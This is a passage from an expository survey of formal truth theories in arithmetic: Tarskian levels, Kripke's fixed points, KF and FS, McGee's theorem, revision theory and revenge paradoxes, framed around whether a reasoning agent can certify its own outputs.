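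The next level needs one more quantifier. Tr₁(x) is the formula "x codes a sentence 'there is a z such that ψ(z)', where ψ has only bounded quantifiers, and for some number m the sentence ψ(m) satisfies Tr₀". (Several quantifiers of the same kind in a row work similarly.) For example, take "there is a z such that B(z)", where B(z) is the sentence above with z in place of 2. B(0) is false because no y is below 0. B(1) is false because y can only be 0, which does not work for x = 2. B(2) is true, so the whole sentence satisfies Tr₁, and Peano arithmetic can prove it.

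The negation of a Π₁ sentence is equivalent to a Σ₁ sentence, so we can define a Π₁ sentence as true exactly when its negation does not satisfy Tr₁. Adding an existential quantifier gives Tr₂, the truth formula for Σ₂ sentences, and the construction continues. *Satisfaction classes in nonstandard models of first-order arithmetic* states that each level has a truth formula, and that Peano arithmetic proves the T-scheme for all sentences of that level, with a separate proof for each sentence.

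Tarski's theorem still holds. Each new level adds an alternation of quantifiers to the truth definition, so a formula that covered all levels would need infinitely many. The liar sentence for Trₙ, equivalent to "this sentence is not Trₙ", has too many alternations to be a Σₙ sentence. It is therefore not Trₙ, so it is true, and Trₙ₊₁ holds of it.

An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can thus certify any single arithmetical output. It counts the quantifier alternations in φ, picks a large enough n and prints Trₙ(⌜φ⌝). This certificate is stronger than "φ is provable" because it is equivalent to φ.

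### Finite parts of Peano arithmetic

Partial truth definitions also let an agent certify its statements in advance. *Incompleteness of boundedly axiomatizable theories* (2023) credits them to the Polish logician Andrzej Mostowski, who used them in 1952 to show that Peano arithmetic proves the consistency of each of its finitely axiomatised parts.

Let F be a finite set of axioms of Peano arithmetic, which therefore includes only finitely many of the induction axioms. Peano arithmetic carries out the same argument a reader would use to show that F is sound.

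1. Choose n large enough for truth at level n to cover all the axioms in F. There are finitely many, so such an n exists.
2. Peano arithmetic proves each axiom in F, and the T-scheme for level n then gives "this axiom is true" for each of them.
3. A proof from F might pass through formulas too complicated for level n even if its conclusion is simple. A theorem of Gerhard Gentzen, cut elimination, removes such detours by rewriting the proof so that every formula in it stays below a fixed complexity. Peano arithmetic can prove this theorem, and n can be large enough from the start to cover all the formulas that remain.
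4. Each rule of inference leads from true formulas to true formulas. By induction on the length of the proof, every line is true.
5. So every sentence of level n that F proves is true at level n. Since 0 = 1 is not true, F does not prove it.

Step 4 applies induction to a property that involves truth at level n. An ordinary formula of arithmetic expresses this property, so Peano arithmetic includes the induction axiom for it. A proof sketch in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) avoids step 3 by starting with a supposed derivation of 0 = 1 from F and then picking a truth predicate that covers every formula in that derivation.

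Peano arithmetic therefore proves that everything a weaker agent outputs up to level n is true, if that agent uses only the axioms in F. Because n can be arbitrarily large, Peano arithmetic also proves every statement of the form "if F proves φ, then φ". Any proof that the stronger agent prints uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some part of the system that the agent can certify.

Peano arithmetic cannot combine these certificates into a proof of its own consistency. Let Fₙ be the first n axioms in a list of the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic proves that each particular Fₙ is consistent. Every proof in Peano arithmetic is a proof in some Fₙ, so the single statement "for every n, Fₙ is consistent" is equivalent to the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove, by Gödel's second theorem. Adding the opposite axiom, "some Fₙ is inconsistent",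 gives a theory that is consistent but ω-inconsistent, since it still proves that each particular Fₙ is consistent.

The recipe that turns n into a proof of "Fₙ is consistent" is mechanical, and Peano arithmetic can prove that it always works. The agent can therefore prove that, for every n, Peano arithmetic proves that Fₙ is consistent. But it can't conclude that every Fₙ is consistent, because it would have to assume that what it proves is true, and Löb's theorem rules out that kind of assumption.

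Artemov (2025) points out in *Non-Compact Proofs* that no single finite part contains all the separate proofs. If some Fₖ contained them all, it would prove its own consistency. For the same reason, Peano arithmetic has no finite axiomatisation unless it is inconsistent.

A finitely axiomatised theory can still prove that its own axioms are true. If ψ is the conjunction of its axioms, the theory proves ψ and therefore, with a suitable partial truth definition, that ψ is true. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) proves a converse, that under mild conditions any theory that proves all its own axioms true has a finite axiomatisation. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot complete the later steps of the soundness argument, which would show that everything provable from the axioms is also true.

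### A truth predicate with its own axioms

To certify all of Peano arithmetic at once, an agent can add True(x) as a new symbol with axioms instead of defining truth. The predicate is typed, meaning it applies only to sentences that do not contain it. This is the first step of Tarski's series, and its usefulness depends on which axioms are chosen.

Adding the T-scheme for arithmetical sentences to Peano arithmetic yields no new theorems of arithmetic, even if induction also covers formulas that contain True(x). A proof can use only finitely many instances of the scheme, and Tarski's list formula already defines truth for finitely many sentences. Replacing True(x) with that formula throughout turns the proof into one in plain Peano arithmetic.

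The T-scheme also does not prove general facts about truth. Tarski observed, for example, that it does not prove "for every sentence, either it or its negation is true". *The liar paradox is a real problem* (2017) explains that such facts matter because an argument for consistency relies on principles like "for any sentences A and B, if A and A → B are both true, then so is B", and the instances for particular sentences do not replace the general statement.

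Tarski's definition of truth proceeds clause by clause, and the clauses can serve as axioms:

- An equation between numerals is true if and only if both sides name the same number.
- "Not A" is true if and only if A is not true.
- "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true, and similarly for "or".
- "For all x, A(x)" is true if and only if A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all true, and similarly for "there is".

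The theory T(PA) adds these compositional axioms to Peano arithmetic, together with induction for formulas that contain True(x). It can then prove, in roughly three steps, that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true. The first step shows that the induction axioms of Peano arithmetic are true. Given any formula A(x), suppose that A(0) is true, and that A(n + 1) is true whenever A(n) is. Induction on the property "A(n) is true" shows that every A(n) is true, so "for all x, A(x)" is true by the last clause. This one argument covers every formula A because True(x) allows the theory to generalise over formulas. The second step shows that the rules of inference preserve truth. The third step shows, by induction on the length of proofs, that every line of every proof in Peano arithmetic is true.

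Two of these three steps use induction on truth. In 1981 Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan proved that a theory very similar to the compositional axioms without this induction has no arithmetical theorems beyond those of Peano arithmetic. So that theory cannot prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, since it would then prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Their proof uses non-standard models. In 2015 Ali Enayat and Visser, and independently Graham Leigh, gave proofs that do not need such models.

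Some of the extra numbers in a non-standard model code "sentences" that are infinitely long when seen from outside the model. One of them is the disjunction "0 ≠ 0 or 0 ≠ 0 or ... or 0 ≠ 0" with a non-standard number of parts. Every part is false, but the clause for "or" handles only one "or" at a time. Without induction, this doesn't guarantee that the whole disjunction is false, and in some models it counts as true.

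Given the compositional axioms, the simple-looking principle "if a finite disjunction is true, then one of its parts is true" is enough to rule this out. It also provides the certificate, because it implies that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The converse principle, "if one part is true, the disjunction is true", adds no new arithmetical theorems. The table follows the results collected by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Uniform reflection is the scheme "for all x, if φ(x) is provable, then φ(x)".

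| Axioms for True(x) added to Peano arithmetic | "Everything Peano arithmetic proves is true" | New theorems of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| T-scheme for arithmetical sentences, full induction | not provable | none |
| Compositional axioms, no induction on truth | not provable | none |
| Compositional axioms, induction on truth for bounded formulas | provable | those obtained by adding uniform reflection any finite number of times |
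| Compositional axioms, full induction | provable | as many as ACA, a theory of numbers and the sets that arithmetic defines |

### Adding reflection again and again

The agent can add every statement of the form "if Peano arithmetic proves φ, then φ" as an axiom instead of using a truth predicate. The larger theory still cannot prove all the corresponding statements about itself, so the agent adds those as well. In 1939 Alan Turing proposed continuing this process beyond all finite stages. The first stage after the finite ones is numbered ω, and its theory combines everything from those stages. The process continues through ω + 1, ω + 2 and further infinite numbers, known as ordinals.

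Turing found that for every true Π₁ sentence there is a version of this progression that proves it by stage ω + 1. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is true, some version proves it. This is not a way around incompleteness, because the result depends on how one describes the theories. A statement that a theory is consistent has to refer to its axioms, and the same axioms can be described in different ways.

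A simplified version of the trick again uses Goldbach's conjecture, C. The theory PA* has the axioms of Peano arithmetic and, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, it also has the axiom 0 = 1. If C is true, PA* has exactly the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic proves that if C is false, PA* contains 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. The statement "PA* is consistent" therefore implies C. An agent that added this statement as a harmless assurance about Peano arithmetic would have assumed Goldbach's conjecture, because only someone who already knows C can tell that the two theories are the same. Turing hid a similar condition in the program that lists the stages below ω.

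Turing conjectured that his method would reach every true sentence of arithmetic. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that it does not, but that adding uniform reflection at each stage, instead of the separate promises, does. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) determined how many stages this takes. Let ω² be ω copies of ω placed one after another, ω³ be ω copies of ω², and so on. If one may choose the description of the order freely, every true sentence with 2n + 1 alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "for all", can be proved in some progression of length at most ωⁿ + 1. For each n ≥ 1 there is also a true Π₂ₙ sentence that no progression of length ωⁿ or less can prove. Every arithmetical truth thus appears at some stage before ω^ω, the limit of ω, ω², ω³ and so on.

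The difficulty returns when the agent must choose how to describe the stages. No single computable description can yield even all true Π₁ sentences, because the resulting theory would be consistent and have a mechanical list of axioms, and the incompleteness theorems show that no such theory proves them all. Feferman also found infinite paths through the possible descriptions along which every arithmetical truth becomes provable. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths, so an agent that could find one could already identify those truths without the progression.

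An agent can guard against hidden assumptions by using only orders that it has already proved to be well-ordered, meaning they have no infinite descending sequences. Feferman developed this idea, called autonomous progression, in his work on predicative mathematics, which accepts the whole numbers and builds up sets from them in stages. Under this restriction, the agent gives up completeness. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) reports that a later hierarchy of reflection principles, patterned on Feferman's, yields no new theorems after the ordinal Γ₀.

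Glanzberg (2003), in *Truth, Reflection, and Hierarchies*, defends Tarski's levels against the objection that they break one concept of truth into many. Glanzberg argues that the concept of mathematical proof breaks up in the same way: whenever someone states precisely what counts as a proof, reflecting on the correctness of that statement leads to a stronger notion. Mathematicians do not find this alarming, and Glanzberg argues that they should not be alarmed about truth either. The comparison makes the lack of a top level less strange, but an agent that wants to certify its own current outputs still has to move up a level.

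### Implicit commitment

Peano arithmetic doesn't prove reflection, so an agent that accepts Peano arithmetic needs some other reason to add it. The usual reason is the implicit commitment thesis, which holds that anyone who accepts a theory is already committed to its soundness. *Axiomatic Truth Theories and Reflection Principles* (De Coster, 2021) explains that, on this view, reflection only makes explicit a trust that was there from the start.

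In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai derive uniform reflection from two weaker assumptions about commitment. The first is that accepting either of two theories commits one to the same statements if a very weak theory of arithmetic proves the two equivalent. The second is that if this weak theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a theory S, then accepting S commits one to "for all x, φ(x)". For an accepted theory S and any formula φ(x), the derivation runs as follows.

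1. Take particular numbers p and n, and consider the sentence "if p codes a proof in S of φ(n), then φ(n)".
2. S proves this sentence. If p codes such a proof, S proves φ(n). If it does not, a calculation in S shows that it does not.
3. Add all these sentences, for every p and n, to the axioms of S. The theorems stay the same, and the weak theory can prove that they do, so by the first assumption the commitments stay the same too.
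4. By the second assumption, one is committed to "for all p and n, if p codes a proof in S of φ(n), then φ(n)". This is uniform reflection for φ.

For theories like Peano arithmetic, neither assumption alone yields anything that S does not prove. The first also rules out the Goldbach trick, because a weak theory cannot prove that PA* is equivalent to Peano arithmetic without proving C. The second assumption is the more significant one because it lets the agent move from infinitely many separate sentences to one general statement. Peano arithmetic could not make this step, even though it certified each of its finite parts.

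Someone who accepts a theory as the limit of a certain kind of reasoning can resist that step. Suppose a finitist trusts only explicit calculation with finite objects, and holds that primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than Peano arithmetic, contains all such reasoning. By Gödel's theorem, this theory cannot prove its own consistency. If accepting the theory committed the finitist to its consistency, the finitist would have to accept a statement that, on their own view, finitist reasoning cannot prove. A defender of the thesis can reply that the finitist drew the limit in the wrong place, and Georg Kreisel did use reflection to work out how far finitism extends. But this reply assumes that reflecting on finitist reasoning is itself finitist, which is the point in dispute.

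Weaver questions the underlying principle "if A is provable, then A", even though it seems obvious that valid reasoning leads to truth. He argues that building this into the definition of a valid proof presupposes a classical notion of truth, which may be missing where sentences lack definite truth values. The doubt has little force for Peano arithmetic, because each of its sentences is true or false in the standard model. It is more serious for an agent whose outputs include sentences about their own truth or provability.

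## Truth predicates that leave some sentences undecided, from 1975

An agent that follows Tarski needs another truth predicate each time it calls one of its own certificates true. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, showed how a single predicate can serve a whole language, including the sentences that contain it. Logicians call such a predicate type-free. Kripke's predicate avoids the liar paradox by being undefined for some sentences, including the liar sentence λ, so neither "λ is true" nor "λ is not true" comes out true.

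### Sentences that become paradoxical by accident

Kripke uses the Watergate scandal to show that no rule about wording or meaning can pick out the paradoxical sentences, which rules out the simpler remedy of banning them and leaving the rest of the language alone. Suppose Jones says, "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false." Ordinarily one would check this by counting Nixon's true and false assertions. But suppose this is all Jones has said about Watergate, and Nixon's assertions are evenly split between true and false, apart from one more, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." If Jones is right, Nixon's extra assertion is true, so most of Nixon's assertions are true and Jones is wrong. If Jones is wrong, the extra assertion is false, so most of them are false and Jones is right.

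Jones's sentence doesn't show this, and Jones may not know it. Kripke concludes that ordinary statements about truth are risky, because unlucky facts can make them paradoxical. Two programs that report on each other's outputs run the same risk, since "most of what the other program prints is false" can be paradoxical, depending on what the other program prints.

A second example counts against fixed levels. John Dean, Nixon's former counsel, says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. In Tarski's series, each statement would need a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Yet the facts can easily settle both. If Dean has made another statement about Watergate that is true, Nixon's claim is false, whether or not Dean's claim about Nixon is true. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate was also false, Dean's claim is true.

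The checking works here because it ends in statements that do not mention truth. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if its truth value can be found in this way. The liar sentence and the truth-teller, "this sentence is true", are both ungrounded. The truth-teller causes no contradiction, but checking whether it is true only leads back to the same sentence.

### Building the predicate in stages

Kripke's construction starts from the language of arithmetic with its standard model and adds a predicate True(x). An ordinary predicate has an extension, the set of things it applies to. True(x) also has an anti-extension, the set of things it definitely does not apply to. If the code of φ is in neither set, True(⌜φ⌝) is undefined.

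The strong Kleene tables, which the logician Stephen Kleene devised for computations that may never finish, determine the values of compound sentences.

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | undefined | false | undefined | true | undefined |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| undefined | true | undefined | undefined | true | true |
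| undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| undefined | false | undefined | false | undefined | undefined |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | undefined | true | false | undefined | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

"Undefined" works like missing information. A compound sentence has a truth value as soon as its defined parts determine one, so "A or B" is true once A is true, even if B is undefined. "For all" behaves like a long "and", and "there is" like a long "or", so one true statement by Dean is enough to make Nixon's claim false.

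The stages run as follows.

1. At stage 0 the extension and the anti-extension are both empty. Work out the value of every sentence on that basis.
2. Put the codes of the true sentences into the extension. Put the codes of the false ones, and all numbers that code no sentence, into the anti-extension. Work out all the values again. This is stage 1.
3. Repeat.

| Stage | 2 + 2 = 4 | True(⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝) | Liar | Truth-teller |
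|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 1 | true | true | undefined | undefined |
| 2 and later | true | true | undefined | undefined |

The sentence 2 + 2 = 4 does not contain the truth predicate, so it is true from the start. Its code is in the extension at stage 1, which makes True(⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝) true there. The statement that True(⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝) is true becomes true at stage 2, and so on. The liar sentence λ always has the same value as "not True(⌜λ⌝)". Both are undefined at stage 0, so the code of λ enters neither the extension nor the anti-extension, and λ stays undefined at every later stage for the same reason. The truth-teller also stays undefined in this way.

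Some sentences become true only after infinitely many stages. One example is "every sentence in the series is true", where the series begins with 2 + 2 = 4 and each later sentence is "the previous sentence is true". Every sentence in the series becomes true at some finite stage, but no finite stage has all of them in the extension. Stage ω combines the sets from all the finite stages, so "every sentence in the series is true" is true there. The construction then continues through ω + 1, ω + 2 and further ordinals.

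The process must eventually stop. In the Kleene tables, replacing an "undefined" input with "true" or "false" never changes a result that was already true or false. Enlarging the two sets can therefore give more sentences a value, but it never removes or reverses one. Since the language has only countably many sentences, the sets cannot grow at every one of uncountably many stages, so at some stage another round adds nothing. Logicians call this a fixed point, an input that a function returns unchanged. At a fixed point, φ and True(⌜φ⌝) have the same value for every sentence φ, because the values that went into the predicate are the ones that come out. Wintein (2011) states the method in general form, for any scheme of values that is monotonic, meaning that added information never overturns a value.

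Starting with empty sets leads to the smallest fixed point, and Kripke formally defines a grounded sentence as one that has a value there. Other starting points lead to other fixed points. The truth-teller stays true if it starts in the extension and stays false if it starts in the anti-extension. As the logician Melvin Fitting points out, the truth-teller is true in some fixed points, false in others and undefined in the rest, while the liar has no classical value in any of them. If the liar had one, λ and "not λ" would have the same value.

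### What the fixed point offers an agent

Consider an agent whose outputs are all true in the smallest fixed point. The sentence "everything I output is true",

for all x, Prov(x) → True(x),

is then also true there. Prov(x) is an arithmetical formula, so it never leaves a sentence undefined. If the agent outputs φ, then φ is true and so is True(⌜φ⌝). If it does not, Prov(⌜φ⌝) is false. Either way the conditional holds. In a classical language, Tarski's theorem prevented any such sentence from having its intended meaning. Kripke's language can express the universal certificate with one predicate that also covers the agent's certificates.

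Being true does not make the sentence provable. If an agent proved it and also proved that 0 = 1 is not true, the agent would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem still rules out.

The agent also cannot output all the truths of the smallest fixed point. Those that don't contain the truth predicate are exactly the truths of arithmetic, so an arithmetical formula that defined the whole set would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski showed to be impossible. The set is much more complicated than arithmetical truth. A sentence belongs to it if it belongs to every set of sentences that obeys the rules of the construction, and this reference to every set cannot be eliminated. Even a machine that could look up the truth value of every arithmetical sentence could not list the truths of the fixed point. A real agent has to reason from axioms that capture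 only some of these truths.

Choosing a logic for those axioms is also difficult. Strong Kleene logic has valid inferences but no logical truths. If λ is the liar sentence, both "if λ then λ" and "if λ is true, then λ" are undefined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent that reasons in this logic may infer φ from "φ is true" and the reverse, but it cannot assert "if φ is true, then φ" or its converse for every sentence φ. The philosopher Hartry Field added a stronger conditional in 2008 to fix this, but it makes the theory considerably more complex.

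### The Kripke–Feferman theory

Solomon Feferman described Kripke's fixed points in classical logic. He kept the extension, discarded the anti-extension, and counted every sentence outside the extension as not true, so that every sentence has a classical value again. The liar sentence is outside the extension, so "λ is not true" holds. The T-scheme still holds for each sentence φ where either φ or its negation is in the extension.

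Feferman's axioms, published in 1991, form a theory called KF, for Kripke and Feferman. They add the following to Peano arithmetic, with induction for formulas that contain True(x):

- An equation is true if and only if both sides name the same number, and its negation is true if and only if they do not.
- "Not not A" is true if and only if A is true.
- "A and B" is true if and only if both parts are true. "Not (A and B)" is true if and only if the negation of one part is true.
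- "For all x, A(x)" is true if and only if A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all true. Its negation is true if and only if the negation of one of these is true.
- "A is true" is true if and only if A is true. "A is not true" is true if and only if the negation of A is true.

These axioms treat negation case by case because "not A is true" is no longer equivalent to "A is not true". Neither the liar sentence nor its negation is in the truth predicate's extension. KF by itself leaves the liar undecided, so logicians usually add a consistency axiom, that no sentence is true together with its negation. In KF this axiom is equivalent to the scheme "if φ is true, then φ" for every sentence φ.

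With this scheme, the first four steps of Montague's proof go through with "true" in place of N. The theory proves that λ is not true, and hence proves λ itself. Montague's fifth step used necessitation to pass from λ to "λ is true", but KF has no such rule, so it remains consistent. Still, an agent that reasons in KF with the consistency axiom prints the liar sentence and also prints that this sentence is not true. It can also check its own proof of λ, so it proves "I output λ, and λ is not true". This goes further than Gödel's theorem, since the agent not only fails to prove that all its outputs are true but proves that one of them is not.

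If one adds the opposite axiom, that every sentence or its negation is true, KF refutes the liar sentence and also proves that it is true. Critics such as Field and the philosopher Leon Horsten object to theories that prove sentences they also prove untrue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a defence: if truth has to rest ultimately on sentences that do not mention truth, then the liar sentence is not true, and the theory correctly proves this. That defence explains the theorem, but it doesn't help a designer who wants "I have proved φ" to be a reason for calling φ true.

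William Reinhardt suggested in 1986 treating KF as a tool and accepting only the sentences φ for which it proves "φ is true". An agent could follow this by printing φ only after KF has proved True(⌜φ⌝), and it would then never print the liar sentence. Whenever KF proves that φ is true, it also proves that True(⌜φ⌝) is true, so the agent can print True(⌜φ⌝) too, as a certificate for φ. Gödel's theorem still prevents the agent from proving that everything it prints this way is true. The agent's reasoning also uses sentences that it would not be willing to print.

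### The Friedman–Sheard theory and McGee's theorem

Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard made the opposite choice in 1987. Their theory FS keeps necessitation and gives up the scheme "if φ is true, then φ". Its axioms for truth are the compositional ones of T(PA), extended to every sentence, including those that contain "true". In particular, "not φ" is true if and only if φ is not true. These axioms alone prove nothing about sentences of the form "it is true that φ is true", so FS adds two rules. Necessitation allows one to conclude that φ is true after proving φ, and its converse allows one to conclude φ after proving that φ is true.

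An agent that reasons in FS can certify every output, then certify the certificate, and so on indefinitely. The liar sentence λ, which is equivalent to "λ is not true", stays undecided. If FS proved λ, it would also prove "λ is true" by necessitation and "λ is not true" by the equivalence. If FS proved "not λ", it would also prove that "not λ" is true, so that λ is not true, and therefore λ.

So the first strength of self-certification holds without exception, but it has an odd consequence. Vann McGee proved in 1985 that theories of this kind are ω-inconsistent. His proof uses a relative of the liar that refers to infinitely many certificates at once. Let γ₀ be a sentence γ, let γ₁ be "γ₀ is true", let γ₂ be "γ₁ is true", and so on. The diagonal lemma lets us choose γ so that FS proves

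γ if and only if not all of γ₀, γ₁, γ₂, ... are true.

1. Suppose that γ fails. Then γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on are all true. In particular γ is true, since γ₀ is γ.
2. Each sentence after γ₀ states that the one before it is true. So for every n, the sentence "γₙ is true" is itself true.
3. By the axiom for "for all", the sentence "for every n, γₙ is true" is true.
4. FS proves that this sentence is equivalent to "not γ". By necessitation the equivalence is true, so "not γ" is true.
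5. Now γ and "not γ" are both true, which contradicts the axiom for "not". The supposition was wrong, and FS proves γ.
6. By necessitation FS proves "γ₀ is true". That is γ₁, so FS also proves "γ₁ is true", and so on for every n. But by step 5 it has also proved that they are not all true.

No contradiction follows, because a proof can contain only finitely many of the statements in step 6. But FS can prove in arithmetic that repeated necessitation always works. It therefore proves that it outputs every γₙ and that some γₙ is not true, and hence that some output of its own is not true. An agent that reasons in FS certifies each of its outputs but denies that they are all true. Adding an axiom that all of FS's outputs are true would make FS inconsistent.

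### Revising a guess about truth

FS proves no false arithmetical sentences, even though it is ω-inconsistent and so cannot be true of the ordinary numbers. The reason comes from another approach to truth, the revision theory, which Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger introduced in 1982 and Gupta and Nuel Belnap set out in a book in 1993.

The revision theory keeps classical logic and the T-scheme, but reads each instance of the scheme as part of a rule for improving a guess at the extension of "true". The first guess can be any set of sentences. The sentences that hold classically under one guess form the next guess, so a sentence is called true at one stage exactly if it held at the stage before. The table begins with the guess that no sentence is true.

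| Stage | Liar | Truth-teller | γ | Sentences γₙ called true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | true | none |
| 1 | false | false | true | γ₀ |
| 2 | true | false | true | γ₀, γ₁ |
| 3 | false | false | true | γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ |
| ω | true | false | false | all |

The liar alternates between true and false forever. The truth-teller keeps whatever value the first guess gave it, so it would have been true at every stage if we had started by calling every sentence true. A sentence of arithmetic has its correct value at every stage. The theory classifies sentences as those that settle on "true", those that settle on "false", and unstable ones like the liar. Gupta and Belnap hold that truth is a circular concept, with a rule for revising its extension instead of one fixed extension.

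Every theorem of FS holds from some finite stage on, whatever the first guess was. The compositional axioms hold from stage 1, and each use of necessitation adds at most one stage. Since arithmetical sentences never change their truth values, the arithmetical theorems of FS are true. McGee's sentence γ is also true at all finite stages, because only finitely many of the γₙ have been called true by then. At stage ω, the guess in the table contains the sentences that have stayed true from some finite stage on. These include all the γₙ, so γ is false at that stage.

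KF is much stronger than FS. Feferman showed that KF proves the same arithmetical sentences as Tarski's series of truth predicates with all levels below the ordinal ε₀, which is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Volker Halbach showed in 1994 that FS proves the same arithmetical sentences as the series with only the finite levels.

| | KF with the consistency axiom | FS |
|---|---|---|
| After proving φ, also proves "φ is true" | not always | always |
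| Proves "if φ is true, then φ" | for every φ | not for every φ |
| Liar sentence | proved, and proved untrue | undecided |
| "Everything I output is true" | refuted | refuted |
| Has a standard model | yes | no |
| Tarskian levels matched | all below ε₀ | all finite ones |

Montague's theorem explains the first two rows, since no consistent theory of this kind can have "always" in one and "for every φ" in the other. Keeping to Kripke's own logic avoids the choice but gives a weaker theory. In 2006 Halbach and Horsten axiomatised the fixed points in a strong Kleene logic that lets an agent infer "φ is true" from φ, and φ from "φ is true". Their theory, PKF, matches Tarski's levels only below ω^ω. It proves less arithmetic than KF because its weaker logic restricts induction on sentences that may be undefined.

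### Revenge

Kripke's language has no word for "undefined", and adding one would bring back the paradox. Let ρ be a sentence equivalent to "ρ is not true or is undefined". If ρ is true, both parts of the "or" are false, so ρ is false. If ρ is false, it is not true, so the first part holds and ρ is true. If ρ is undefined, the second part holds and ρ is true. So ρ cannot consistently have any of the three values. Philosophers call ρ a revenge sentence because it uses the notion of being undefined, which resolved the original paradox, to create another.

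Kripke's argument for a fixed point requires that later stages never change a value already assigned, but "φ is undefined" would be true at an early stage and become false once φ received a value. With such a predicate in the language, the sets might not keep growing, and with ρ in the language they cannot reach a fixed point.

Even without the new word, the agent cannot state Kripke's solution in the language to which it applies. "The liar is not true" is undefined there, just like the liar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a short calculation in strong Kleene logic shows that "λ is neither true nor false", where λ is the liar, is equivalent to "λ is both true and false". A defender of undefined sentences therefore has to reject the claim that λ is true without asserting that it is not true. An agent that can only print sentences cannot do this unless its designers give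 it a separate signal for rejection.

Weaver's objection to Tarski's levels also applies to Kripke's stages. In a language that can express "this sentence does not evaluate as true at any stage of Kripke's construction", one can prove that sentence, but Kripke's predicate does not apply to it. Weaver argues that calling the sentence "ungrounded" or "indeterminate" does not help, because either label implies that it is not true, which is what it states. The problem returns if we distinguish grounded truth from a wider kind, because a sentence can then state that it is true in neither sense.

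Classical theories have a similar problem. Suppose a theory has a predicate H(x), read as "x is determinate", and proves that the T-scheme holds for every determinate sentence. Take a sentence C equivalent to "C is not determinate or not true". If C were determinate, the first part would be false, so C would be equivalent to "C is not true", which contradicts the T-scheme for C. The theory therefore proves that C is not determinate, and from this it proves C itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this argument to Reinhardt and, more recently, Andrew Bacon. It applies to KF and to two later theories designed to classify the liar properly, Feferman's DT (2008) and Kentaro Fujimoto and Halbach's CD (2024). An agent that used any of these theories could not adopt the rule "whatever I have proved is determinate".

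Philosophers have replied to revenge in several ways.

McGee, Terence Parsons and Scott Soames hold, in effect, that a truth predicate only needs to ensure that φ and "φ is true" always agree. On this view, the predicate doesn't need to express the further fact that the liar sentence is not true. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to understand the word "true", but it is less satisfactory for an agent that is supposed to report which of its sentences it cannot vouch for.

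Field introduces an operator "determinately" and describes the liar as not determinately true. Classifying a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not determinately true" then requires a stronger operator, "determinately determinately", and so on without end. The agent can classify each such sentence with an operator further along the series, but no single operator classifies them all. Describing the undefined cases therefore requires levels again, which a single truth predicate was supposed to make unnecessary.

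Graham Priest accepts that the liar sentence is both true and not true, and changes the logic so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. An agent with this logic can easily state the liar's status. Critics reply that the agent now has trouble saying that an ordinary sentence is true without also being false. This matters a great deal for a certificate, because "φ is true" no longer rules out that φ is false.

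Contextualists such as Charles Parsons, Tyler Burge and Michael Glanzberg see the liar paradox as a revenge problem from the start. They hold that reasoning about the liar sentence changes the context. The sentence does not express a truth in the first context, and one can correctly say so in the wider context that results. This approach keeps classical logic, but contextualists must restrict what "any context" covers in order to handle a sentence that denies being true in any context.

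In 2020 Julien Murzi and Lorenzo Rossi gave a general template for revenge. They argued that all the main kinds of nonclassical theory fail to characterise either the paradoxical sentences or the unparadoxical ones. Yablo (1985), in *Truth and reflection*, had already asked whether new paradoxes would arise from adding stronger connectives to such a language, including exclusion negation, which makes "not A" true whenever A is anything other than true. Exclusion negation does create a new paradox in Kripke's setting, where a liar sentence that uses it behaves exactly like ρ.

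### A robot with four truth values

Majkić (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption*, proposes a robot in which neural networks handle perception and language while a four-valued logical system stores what the robot knows and draws conclusions from it. The four values are true, false, unknown and inconsistent. The philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed them in 1977 for computers that receive incomplete or conflicting reports. Negation swaps true and false and leaves the other two unchanged.

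Majkić's robot treats whatever is missing from its database as unknown, whereas databases often treat it as false. New experience can change a basic statement from unknown to true or false, and conflicting experience can make it permanently inconsistent. The statements "φ is true" and "I know φ" always have the same value as φ.

Majkić proves that the liar sentence causes no contradiction in this logic. If λ has the value "inconsistent", then so do "λ is true" and its negation. λ and "λ is not true" therefore have the same value, which makes the equivalence between them true. The value "unknown" would also have worked, because negation leaves it unchanged too.

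The logic also makes "if I know φ, then φ" true for every φ, along with two other standard principles of knowledge. This looks like the second strength of self-certification, but it holds only because "I know φ" and φ have the same value by definition. The reverse conditional, "if φ, then I know φ", is true for the same reason. The robot therefore cannot use such a predicate to express that one of its conclusions might be wrong, or that there are truths it has not found.

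The proof about the liar covers one sentence. It does not show that all the robot's sentences can have values that fit together, which is what Kripke's fixed point establishes for his language. Whether they can depends on the robot's other vocabulary. The logic has a constant sentence for each of the four values, and an equivalence sign that is strictly two-valued: "A ⇔ B" is true if A and B have the same value, and false otherwise. With these the robot can express "φ has exactly the value true" by writing

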